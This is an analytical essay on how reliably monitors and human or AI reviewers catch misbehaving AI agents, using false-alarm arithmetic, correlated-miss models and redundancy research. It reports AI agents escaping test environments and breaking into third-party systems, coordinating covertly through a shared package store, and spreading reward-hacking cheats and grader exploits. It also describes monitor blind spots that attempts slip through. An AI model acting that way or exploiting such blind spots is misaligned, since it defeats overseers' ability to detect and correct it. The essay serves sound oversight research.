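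SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the fourth incident, found in the batch of transcripts that this search missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit the exercise, but a flaw in the setup prevented it. It then found a route to the internet, broke into a third party's system and gained administrator access.

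A search can miss an incident because it never examines the right transcript, or because it examines the transcript and judges it harmless. The evidence points to the first cause here, since Anthropic found the incident once it scanned the missing batch. Anthropic says it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents look for relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In the pipeline formula, the problem was *c*. A better classifier would not have helped, because it would never have received the transcript.

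The search did not cover one of the four known incidents, and readers of the July announcement had no way to tell this from the figure of 141,006 runs.

The later search was much broader, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of agents started by other agents, and many tests unrelated to security. The first scan looked for signs such as public network addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) on to Claude.

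The wider search makes another selection failure less likely, but the first scan could select only what it was designed to find. It might have missed an agent that deleted files inside the company without going online. Finding four known incidents again is also a weak test of the miss rate, because the company already knew what they looked like.

Network logs could provide a second record that doesn't depend on the transcripts, but they add coverage only if someone reads them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked whether anyone had collected such logs for the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

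### How many flags are real

Full coverage solves the sampling problem but produces many false alarms. A monitor that checked ten million episodes a day, once each, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would raise about 40,000 false flags a day, because nearly all the episodes are harmless. If there were one real attempt per million episodes and the monitor missed 17% of them, it would also flag 8.3 real attempts a day on average, or about one in every 4,800 flags.

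Writing *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

share of flags that are real = *a*(1 − *m*) / [*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*]

Eliminating misses would hardly help, since only one flag in 4,000 would then be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth instead would raise the share to about one in 480. The attempt rate matters just as much. If one episode in a thousand were an attempt, about one in six of the same monitor's flags would be real. As agents become better behaved, reviewers therefore have to search through more false alarms for each attempt they find.

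At five minutes per flag, reviewing 40,000 flags a day would take more than 3,300 hours, or over 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Anthropic's pipeline for internal traffic sends about 50 agent runs a week to its researchers, according to the blog post. If those researchers read 50 randomly chosen flags a week from the example, they would see a real attempt about once every two years.

### How review capacity limits the miss rate

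The usual way to reduce flags is to raise the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more attempts. How many more it misses depends on how well its suspicion scores separate attempts from harmless episodes.

The next table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is set so that one threshold gives a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate. The other rows use different thresholds, with ten million episodes and ten attempts a day.

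| False-alarm rate | False flags a day | Miss rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.4% | 40,000 | 17% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 54% | 1 in 220 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 87% | 1 in 9 |

Suppose staff can review 1,000 flags a day and always judge them correctly. At a threshold with a 17% miss rate, they can read only one flag in 40. If they choose at random, the pipeline catches 0.83 / 40, or about 2%, of attempts. Raising the threshold until the miss rate is 54% lets them read nearly every flag, and the pipeline catches 46% of attempts. That is over 20 times as many, even though the monitor does much worse in a test at this threshold. Staff could also keep the lower threshold and read the 1,000 highest-scoring flags, but that amounts to raising the threshold.

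To reach the strictest target in the previous section, a miss rate of one in a million, this monitor would have to flag 87% of harmless episodes. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the extreme rows are the least reliable. If some attempts look exactly like ordinary work, the monitor may miss them even at a very low threshold.

A high false-alarm rate can also lead a developer to switch a monitor off. Anthropic tested the classifiers that block customers from using its models for hacking on the records of the first three incidents it found. The classifiers would have blocked all three, but they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each record, including many before the model reached the public internet. The exercise instructions alone were enough to trigger them. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in security tests because they flag so much, so they didn't cover the tests in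 which the incidents happened.

Developers can instead tell a monitor to ignore a known source of false alarms. For example, auto mode's classifier has instructions not to block the intended activities of hacking exercises. In one of the three incidents, an internal research model broke into a real company's application during such an exercise, and auto mode would have blocked only 7% of its actions. Anthropic suggests that this instruction may explain the low rate, since the run looked unusually similar to a normal exercise.

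### Adding a slower second stage

A developer can get a better tradeoff between misses and false alarms by monitoring in two stages. The first stage uses little compute and a low threshold, and it passes its flags to a slower, more thorough model. People review only what the second model also flags. The second stage can be slow because it processes only a small part of the traffic.

At the 10% false-alarm rate and 1% miss rate shown in the table, the first stage passes on about a million false flags a day. If the second stage rejects 99.9% of those and keeps 80% of the real attempts it receives, human reviewers get about 1,000 false flags a day. The two stages together flag 0.99 × 0.8, or 79%, of attempts. A single stage that gave reviewers the same workload flagged 46%.

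However, the second stage also discards a fifth of the attempts the first stage caught, and it can't recover any that the first stage missed. The second stage in Anthropic's auto mode likewise sharply reduces false alarms but increases misses. A developer that published only the first stage's 1% miss rate would leave out 20 of the 21 attempts in every hundred that the two stages together miss.

The second stage's false-alarm rate is also probably higher in use than on a random sample of ordinary work, because every harmless episode it receives looked suspicious enough for the first stage to flag. The developer therefore needs to measure that rate on real flags from the first stage.

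### Human reviewers and rare targets

The factor *h* is easy to overestimate because people often miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered artificial images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

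Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped breast X-rays showing cancer into radiologists' normal screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. The radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers in a test where half of the cases were positive.

The exact percentages may not carry over, because reading a transcript differs from searching an image, especially if the monitor has marked a passage and explained why it is suspicious. But real attempts in the two-stage example would still make up less than 1% of what people read. If reviewers in that example missed 30% of flagged attempts instead of 7%, the chance of catching an attempt would fall from 74% to 55%.

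Some direct evidence about human reviewers comes from Anthropic, though it concerns flawed training environments rather than harmful agents. The company uses automated monitors to find environments that reward a model for cheating, and a person decides on each flag. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

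The rarity of real problems probably doesn't explain those dismissals, because Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems during a month-long freeze. Workload may have contributed, as may the criteria for dismissing a flag, which Anthropic has since begun to tighten. The case shows that reviewers can overrule correct flags even when real problems are fairly common.

One remedy is to mix synthetic attacks into the reviewers' normal work without telling them which ones they are. If ten of the 60 transcripts reviewers read each week were synthetic attacks, at least one in six should be judged an attack, so reviewers would no longer expect every flag to be false. The developer could also measure *h* continuously. A test in which reviewers know that half of the cases are attacks would probably give too favorable a figure.

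### AI reviewers

AI can do the reviewing when there are too many transcripts for people to read. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 850 working years, so Anthropic could not realistically have hired enough people to do it.

AI review can also leave people with few enough cases to read carefully. After the eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' conversations, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had written in that period. The Next Web reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Excluding those and the transcripts from red-teaming, the deliberate testing of a model's defenses, left 62, and the company found no worrying misuse in them.

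An AI reviewer adds its own misses to the pipeline, and they are hard to detect. In its study of the security-test incidents, Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders. Staff read flagged outputs but couldn't check all the graders' verdicts by hand, and the company warns that some graders may be badly designed or calibrated. Reviewing flagged outputs can reveal false alarms, but finding misses requires reading the transcripts that the AI reviewer passed. When attempts are rare, a small sample of those transcripts will probably contain no misses.

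AI reviewers can get important cases wrong. In the PyPI incident, the monitor concluded that the activity was permitted because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. A second AI reviewer that read the same reasoning could make the same mistake. Removing the reasoning helped in that case, but it could make a monitor miss other attacks. The monitor flagged the internal research model's attack after the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the attack without that description.

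AI reviewers therefore make a much lower threshold practical, but the pipeline can't recognize real attempts any better than they do. The case for using them is strongest when they reject obvious false alarms and leave uncertain cases to people. Real attempts then make up a larger share of the cases people review, which reduces the prevalence effect.

Some monitors act without waiting for a human reviewer. Anthropic now runs a classifier in its test environments that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. This brings *h* close to one for the attempts it flags and removes the delay before a response, but every false alarm ends a harmless task. An engineer can rerun a test, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the same policy applied to ten million customer episodes a day would interrupt 40,000 of them.

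## Why instances of the same model are missed together

The campaign and cumulative formulas assumed that misses are independent. That assumption is hard to defend when one monitor watches millions of copies of one model. If the monitor classifies some kind of attempt as harmless in one episode, it will probably do the same in the next thousand.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attempts on average, and each faces ten attempts. The first monitor's misses are independent, so it has a 65% chance of missing at least one attempt (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing all ten (0.1¹⁰).

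The other monitor has a blind spot, a kind of attempt that it misses nearly every time. In this example, attempts come in ten equally common kinds, and the monitor always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. If all ten attempts are of the same kind because they come from copies of one model in the same situation, the monitor has a 90% chance of catching all ten and a 10% chance of missing all ten.

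| Ten attempts, 10% average miss rate | At least one miss | No catch at all |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared blind spot | 10% | 10% |

The monitor with the blind spot is much safer if a single miss is enough to cause the harm, but it is a billion times more likely to fail against a campaign that needs ten successes. Both monitors miss one attempt in ten on average, so a developer cannot tell from the average miss rate which one they have.

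### What the instances have in common

Copies of a model have identical weights, so they tend to respond to the same prompt in similar ways. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a model that seems to have learned in training to use an internal store of software packages as a message board. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the store. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack during that period. In early July the company blocked the routes it knew about, but within days instances of that model found a new one.

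*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two instances of one model fail on the same task. Pairs of agents running a small Mistral model attempted 6,000 retail and finance tasks, and a program scored the results. One agent failed 39% of the tasks and the other 37%. Independent agents with those failure rates would both fail on 14.6% of tasks, but these two both failed on 36.3%. The correlation between their failures was 0.92, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The second agent built on the first one's work, which could explain part of this, but failures were also strongly correlated when agents worked without seeing each other's output.

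Similar tasks may matter even more than identical weights. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent's model with one from another company, the correlation fell only to 0.82, presumably because some tasks were hard for both models. These figures describe failed tasks and don't directly measure how often a monitor's misses coincide. But a monitor judges actions in the context of the task, so a task that makes a harmful step look routine will do so in every episode that includes it. The hacking exercise that made a real break-in look normal to auto mode may be an example.

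Tasks also influence which agents make attempts. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anderson similarly warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that many agents at an AI company work in the same codebase, so anything in it that leads one agent astray could affect all of them.

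The same monitor also checks every instance. Anthropic published test results for its internal monitor in April 2026, and the catch rate depended heavily on the kind of attempt. The monitor flagged every transcript in one synthetic set with dangerous or scheming behavior. It caught almost nothing when tested against the best strategy devised by the METR employee who attacked the system. Anthropic also scored each of that employee's ten medium-effort strategies, and the monitor largely stopped the equivalent of 7.5 of them.

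Suppose the other 2.5 strategies always get past the monitor, and all copies of an agent settle on the same strategy at random. Ten attempts would then all get through 25% of the time. If each attempt instead had an independent 25% chance of being missed, all ten would get through about once in a million tries.

Agents may not find the attack strategies that an expert finds in three weeks. When a model devised the attacks instead, the monitor stopped 14 of 15 groups of attacks. But an agent can also end up by accident in a situation that the monitor handles poorly. On one difficult set of tests, the catch rate fell from 87% to 63% when a long stretch of harmless work came before the harmful part, as it does in every long episode.

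Updates are another shared cause, because a change to a prompt, monitor or filter usually takes effect in every episode at once. Such a change can raise the average catch rate and still create a blind spot. When Anthropic let its monitor reason in writing before giving a verdict, the catch rate rose from 70% to 93% in 69 test runs where a model had completed a harmful side task. On seven real transcripts of reckless or risky behavior, the monitor caught five instead of six, a difference too small to mean much. Anthropic also regularly updates the filters that discard false alarms, but does not measure how many real attempts they discard. A filter that removes a common false alarm will also remove any real attempt that looks like it, in every episode from then on.

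Engineers have the same problem with backup systems. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on running AI models across many computers, warns that copies in different places may still depend on one software update channel, so one fault can affect them all. In Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap, one setting affected 133 million conversations.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also shared gaps in oversight. OpenAI had deliberately left its product safeguards out of the test runs. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke in. A human decision can also create a gap that many agents share. On 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it, a judgment that applied to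 every agent in the run.

### Agents that influence each other

The causes described so far would operate even if no agent knew about the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's test, in which agents could communicate. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined it.

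Attempts can therefore come in bursts. If a deployment averaged ten attempts a day but they came in bursts of 700, a burst would occur every 70 days on average. A developer could go two months without evidence of a problem and then face hundreds of attempts in a day or two.

It is hard to tell from the incident how much the agents influenced each other. Anderson points out that they probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to join. Experimenters can separate influence from this kind of selection by showing different things to otherwise identical agents.

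*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They had instructions not to game the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

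Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put 408 of them in teams for three rounds. Teammates shared a record of their code that showed whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Each row of the table below shows a different model, and only the record changes across the columns.

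| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | Cheated after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Whether an agent cheats depends heavily on the model, and also on the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When Vaid told lone gpt-5.6-luna agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A developer could put a similar sentence in every instance's prompt without expecting any harm.

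Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Each network included one planted cheater and several planted honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they gave warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the clustering of cheating depended on the situation.

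This is strong evidence that attempts cluster, at least for this kind of cheating, but Vaid did not measure whether a monitor's misses cluster too. The closest thing to a monitor was an AI reviewer that passed one of 172 cheats, and a single miss cannot show whether misses cluster. The cheats may also have looked different from one another to a monitor, since every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own code.

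The reviewer's low miss rate did not stop the cheat from spreading. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheat, 59 went on to cheat, even though it was nearly always labeled as rejected by the reviewer. Blocking an attempt may therefore do little good if other agents can still read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

If misses lead to new attempts, the attempt rate is no longer independent of the monitor. Suppose caught attempts disappear from view, while each missed attempt prompts *s* further attempts on average. An attempt then leads to *ms* further attempts, each of those leads to *ms* more, and so on. Adding up the series gives

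total attempts = original attempts / (1 − *ms*)

With a 10% miss rate and five imitators per miss, the total number of attempts is twice the original number. With ten imitators per miss, *ms* reaches 1, and new attempts would continue until the agents ran out of opportunities or somebody intervened. Halving the miss rate to 5% would bring the total back to twice the original number.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which attempts to cheat clustered, and so did the grader's failures to catch them. The agents were proving theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One discovered that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols without changing its text, and the grader would still accept the proof. This could make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically put accepted proofs in a shared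 library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones and, through them, the flaw in the grader. The agents had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

### When the miss rate varies by kind of attempt

A simple model covers both independent misses and complete blind spots. Let *M* be the miss rate for the kind of attempt that the agents happen to make. It varies from kind to kind, and its average, weighted by how common each kind is, equals the overall miss rate *m*. Suppose *k* attempts are all of the same kind, and the misses are independent once that kind is fixed. The chance that all of them pass is then *M*ᵏ for that kind. Because the developer does not know in advance which kind it will face, the overall chance is the average over all kinds:

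P(all *k* attempts pass) = average of *M*ᵏ ≥ *m*ᵏ

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality. For *k* above 1, the curve *x*ᵏ bends upwards, so kinds with a high miss rate add more to the average than kinds with a low miss rate take away. The two sides are equal only if every kind has the same miss rate.

The chance of at least one miss moves the other way, because the curve (1 − *x*)ᵏ also bends upwards:

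P(at least one miss) = 1 − average of (1 − *M*)ᵏ ≤ 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

Take the earlier monitor whose 10% average combines a 5% miss rate for overeager agents (90% of attempts) with 55% for prompt injection. If ten attempts all have the same cause, the chance that they all pass is

0.9 × 0.05¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.00025

or about 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 10 billion for independent misses. Nearly all of this comes from prompt injection, although it causes only a tenth of the attempts. The chance of at least one miss falls from 65% to 46%.

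Miss rates must differ between kinds of attempt, and the attempts must share a kind, to produce this result. If the kind of each of the ten attempts were drawn independently at random, each would have a 10% chance of passing whatever happened to the others, and the chance that all ten passed would again be 1 in 10 billion. Shared weights, tasks and messages make it likely that many attempts are of the same kind.

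### The beta-binomial model

A real monitor faces many kinds of attempt, and nobody knows the miss rate for each. Statisticians often handle this variation by assuming that the miss rate *M* follows a beta distribution, which covers rates between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The number of misses among *k* attempts of one kind then follows a beta-binomial distribution.

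To choose α and β, a developer needs the average miss rate and the correlation between misses. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The correlation ρ between two attempts of the same kind equals the variance of *M* divided by *m*(1 − *m*). For a beta distribution, the mean and the correlation are

*m* = α / (α + β) and ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

Solving these gives α = *m*(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − *m*)(1/ρ − 1). With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 8.1.

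Averaging *M*ᵏ over the beta distribution gives a product of *k* fractions:

P(all *k* attempts pass) = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + *k* − 1)/(α + β + *k* − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt passes if all the earlier ones did. In the example, the first attempt has a 0.9/9, or 10%, chance of passing. If it passes, the second has a 1.9/10, or 19%, chance. After nine passes, the tenth has a 55% chance, because by then the agents have very likely found a kind of attempt that the monitor handles badly. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 1.7 in 100,000, which is roughly 170,000 times the probability if the misses were independent.

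The table gives results for other correlations, all with a 10% average miss rate.

| Correlation | At least one miss in 10 attempts | No catch in 10 attempts | No catch in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 600 billion |
| 0.25 | 39% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 1 in 76 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 1 in 18 | 1 in 31 |
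| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

These figures assume that a beta distribution describes the monitor well. The average miss rate and the correlation don't determine the chance of total evasion, because very different patterns can share both. Each of the three monitors below has a 10% average miss rate and a correlation of 0.25.

| How the miss rate varies | All ten attempts pass |
|---|---|
| 5% for nine-tenths of attempts, 55% for the rest | 1 in 4,000 |
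| Beta distribution | 1 in 1,000 |
| 7.5% for most attempts, 100% for a blind spot covering 2.7% | 1 in 37 |

More data on pairs of attempts would not distinguish between these monitors. Bhardwaj and colleagues show the danger by simulating three components working together. Their simulated system matched a standard statistical model in how often each component and each pair succeeded, but the system as a whole succeeded less often than the model implied. A lower bound on reliability that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because the extra data made the bound more precise around the wrong value.

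A developer would learn more by measuring the miss rate separately for each kind of attempt it can think of. That would show whether any known kind has a miss rate near 100%, but it wouldn't cover kinds that nobody has thought to test.

### How much correlation the defender's advantage survives

Under the beta model, a large deployment still helps the defender at moderate correlations, because more attempts give the monitor more chances to catch one. With a correlation of 0.25, going from ten attempts to a hundred makes the monitor almost 400 times less likely to miss every attempt. With a correlation of 0.8, the same increase cuts that probability by less than half. If the monitor has a complete blind spot, more attempts do not help at all, because it misses every one.

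How much correlation a developer can tolerate depends on how sure they want to be of catching at least one of ten attempts. The next table shows the highest tolerable correlation for each probability of doing so, assuming a monitor with a 10% average miss rate.

| Required chance of at least one catch | Beta distribution | Complete blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 0.009 |

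The limits in the blind-spot column correspond to a blind spot that covers 1% or 0.1% of attempts, with a single miss rate for all other attempts. The size of the blind spot is easier to interpret than the correlation because it sets a minimum chance that every attempt goes undetected, however many similar attempts are made.

Anthropic claims only that monitoring would *probably* catch at least one attempt, so its repeated-attempts argument needs much less than a 99% chance of doing so. Even a blind spot covering 10% of attempts leaves a 90% chance. Correlation therefore doesn't defeat the argument as Anthropic states it, but it does prevent the same reasoning from supporting a claim such as "one in a million" unless the developer can show that any blind spots are extremely small.

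Scale helps monitoring more when the attempts vary. Suppose the ten attempts fall into three unrelated groups, each with its own 10% chance of landing in the blind spot. All ten would then pass once in 1,000 times, instead of once in ten. If all ten were unrelated, the chance would fall back to 1 in 10 billion. A computer security paper, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), makes the equivalent point about attackers. Defenses that stop one use of a technique will typically stop every repetition, so an attacker gains little from scale without varying the attempts. When a technique does work, its repetitions likewise give the defender little extra chance of stopping it.

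A growing deployment probably brings more variety, because customers use agents for more kinds of work. But a thousand agents that work on the same task or read the same message board may give monitors only a few independent chances to catch a problem.

Fixing the problems that a monitor finds can also raise the share of remaining problems that it misses. Suppose agents make ten kinds of attempt equally often, and the monitor always catches nine kinds and never catches the tenth. If the developer trains the agents to stop making the nine kinds it knows about, the number of attempts falls by 90% but the number of misses stays the same, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 100%. The developer's records would then show no new attempts.

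Somebody then has to find the blind spot by other means. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the incident only on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, while investigating an alert about different activity. OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere in the company that day.

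## How much a second monitor adds

One remedy for a blind spot is to add a second monitor and act when either one flags an episode. In the two-stage arrangement described earlier, by contrast, both stages had to flag an attempt, so the second could only add misses.

If the two monitors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of attempts, a natural estimate of the share that both miss is *m*₁ × *m*₂. By that estimate, if each monitor misses 10% of attempts, 1% would get past two monitors and one in a million would get past six, which is the strictest target considered so far.

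The multiplication is valid only if the second monitor does as well on the attempts that the first one missed as it does on attempts in general. Without that premise, the formula is

P(both miss) = *m*₁ × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses, the joint miss rate stays at the first monitor's rate, *m*₁, and the second monitor adds only false alarms.

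### Why hard attempts break the multiplication

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the teams' mistakes overlap even if they never communicate, and their argument applies equally to monitors.

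Write θ(*x*) for the difficulty of attempt *x*, meaning the chance that a monitor built in a given way misses it. The average of θ over all attempts is the ordinary miss rate *m*. Suppose a developer builds two monitors separately in that way. On any particular attempt their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all attempts gives

P(both miss) = average of θ² = *m*² + variance of θ

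The variance is never negative, so multiplying the miss rates underestimates the chance that both monitors miss, unless every attempt is equally hard. When the first monitor misses an attempt, that attempt is more likely to be a hard one, so the second monitor is more likely to miss it too.

The earlier monitor misses 5% of attempts by overeager agents, which make up 90% of attempts, and 55% of prompt injections, which make up the other 10%. Prompt injections therefore account for 55% of its misses, so those misses are much harder to catch than attempts in general. A second monitor of the same design misses 32.5% of them, which makes the joint miss rate 3.25%, compared with 1% if the two monitors' misses were independent. The table shows the effect of adding more monitors of this design.

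| Monitors | Joint miss rate if all misses were independent | Joint miss rate when difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 0.28% |

With this variation in difficulty, the developer would need 20 monitors to reach one in a million. If some attempts had a difficulty of 100%, no number of monitors would be enough. The mathematics is the same as for several similar attempts facing one monitor, with the roles of monitors and attempts swapped.

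Multiplying miss rates is no safer when the rates are low. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs, because 99% of inputs never cause a failure and most of the rest are hard. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the 0.0034% you get by multiplying their failure rates.

The rule for combining verdicts matters too. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting, which makes failure more likely on any input that most versions get wrong. If three monitors from the table decided by majority vote, they would miss 57% of prompt injections, compared with 55% for one monitor, and 6.4% of all attempts. Acting on any single flag would reduce the share of all attempts missed to 1.7%.

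However, acting whenever either of two monitors raises a flag can nearly double the false alarms, and a developer who accepts that increase could lower the first monitor's threshold instead. In the earlier bell-curve example, one monitor had a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate. Letting its false-alarm rate rise to 0.8% would cut its miss rate to about 12%. A second monitor that also brought the total false-alarm rate to 0.8% would therefore have to catch about a third of the first one's misses to do as well.

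### Monitors with different strengths

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed two different processes, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint miss rate becomes

P(both miss) = *m*ₐ × *m*ᵦ + covariance of θₐ and θᵦ

where the subscripts refer to A and B. The covariance is positive if the same attempts tend to be hard for both designs, and negative if attempts that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two monitors can therefore do better than independent ones.

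Suppose monitor A is the one from the table, and monitor B misses 11% of attempts by overeager agents but only 1% of prompt injections. Each misses 10% of attempts on average, but only 0.55% get past both. That is a little over half the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates, and about a sixth of what two copies of monitor A would miss.

Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair never has a higher joint miss rate than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because (θₐ − θᵦ)² cannot be negative. Littlewood and Miller also found that when a system needs only one working version, a developer should, other things being equal, spread its versions as evenly as possible over the available methods.

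The qualification "other things being equal" matters because a weak monitor can be very different from a good one and still be the wrong one to add. Suppose monitor B misses 40% of every kind of attempt, so its misses are unrelated to A's. Together, A and B then miss 4% of attempts, while two copies of A miss 3.25%.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They report that one pair of methods showed it, but in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Measuring it also took dozens of programs. A developer with one monitor of each kind can't estimate θ for either design, and can only run both monitors on the same attempts and count how many both miss.

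### The beta factor

Safety analysts often use a simpler rule for backup equipment, for example in nuclear plants. They assume that a share β of each component's failures has a common cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. For *n* monitors with the same miss rate, this gives

P(all miss) = β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)ⁿ

With a miss rate *m* of 10% and a β of 10%, two monitors together miss 1.8% of attempts. Six miss 1.0%, and adding more barely helps, because the combined miss rate can't fall below β*m*, which is 1% here.

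PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual for reliability software, omits the independent term and keeps only β*m*. That is reasonable for equipment that fails once in a thousand demands, because two independent failures at once would be extremely rare. For two monitors that each have a 10% miss rate, this simplification would leave out almost half of their joint misses.

The rule also assumes that a common cause always makes every component fail. A β of 27% reproduces the earlier table's 3.25% joint miss rate for two monitors, but it gives 2.7% for six, when the correct figure is 0.28%. US nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models that separately estimate how often two, three or more components fail together. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) provides starting values for one such model.

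### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of independence. Students at two American universities, some 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests.

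Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates would predict about 127 joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

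Some programs' failures overlapped almost completely. One program from the University of Virginia failed 71 times, and the same two programs from the University of California at Irvine also failed in all 71 cases. If those three programs had voted, the other two would not have prevented any of the first program's failures.

The shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had been hardest.

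The result led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment was small, that its programmers lacked a disciplined process, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They said that their own study found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, so a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the shared faults.

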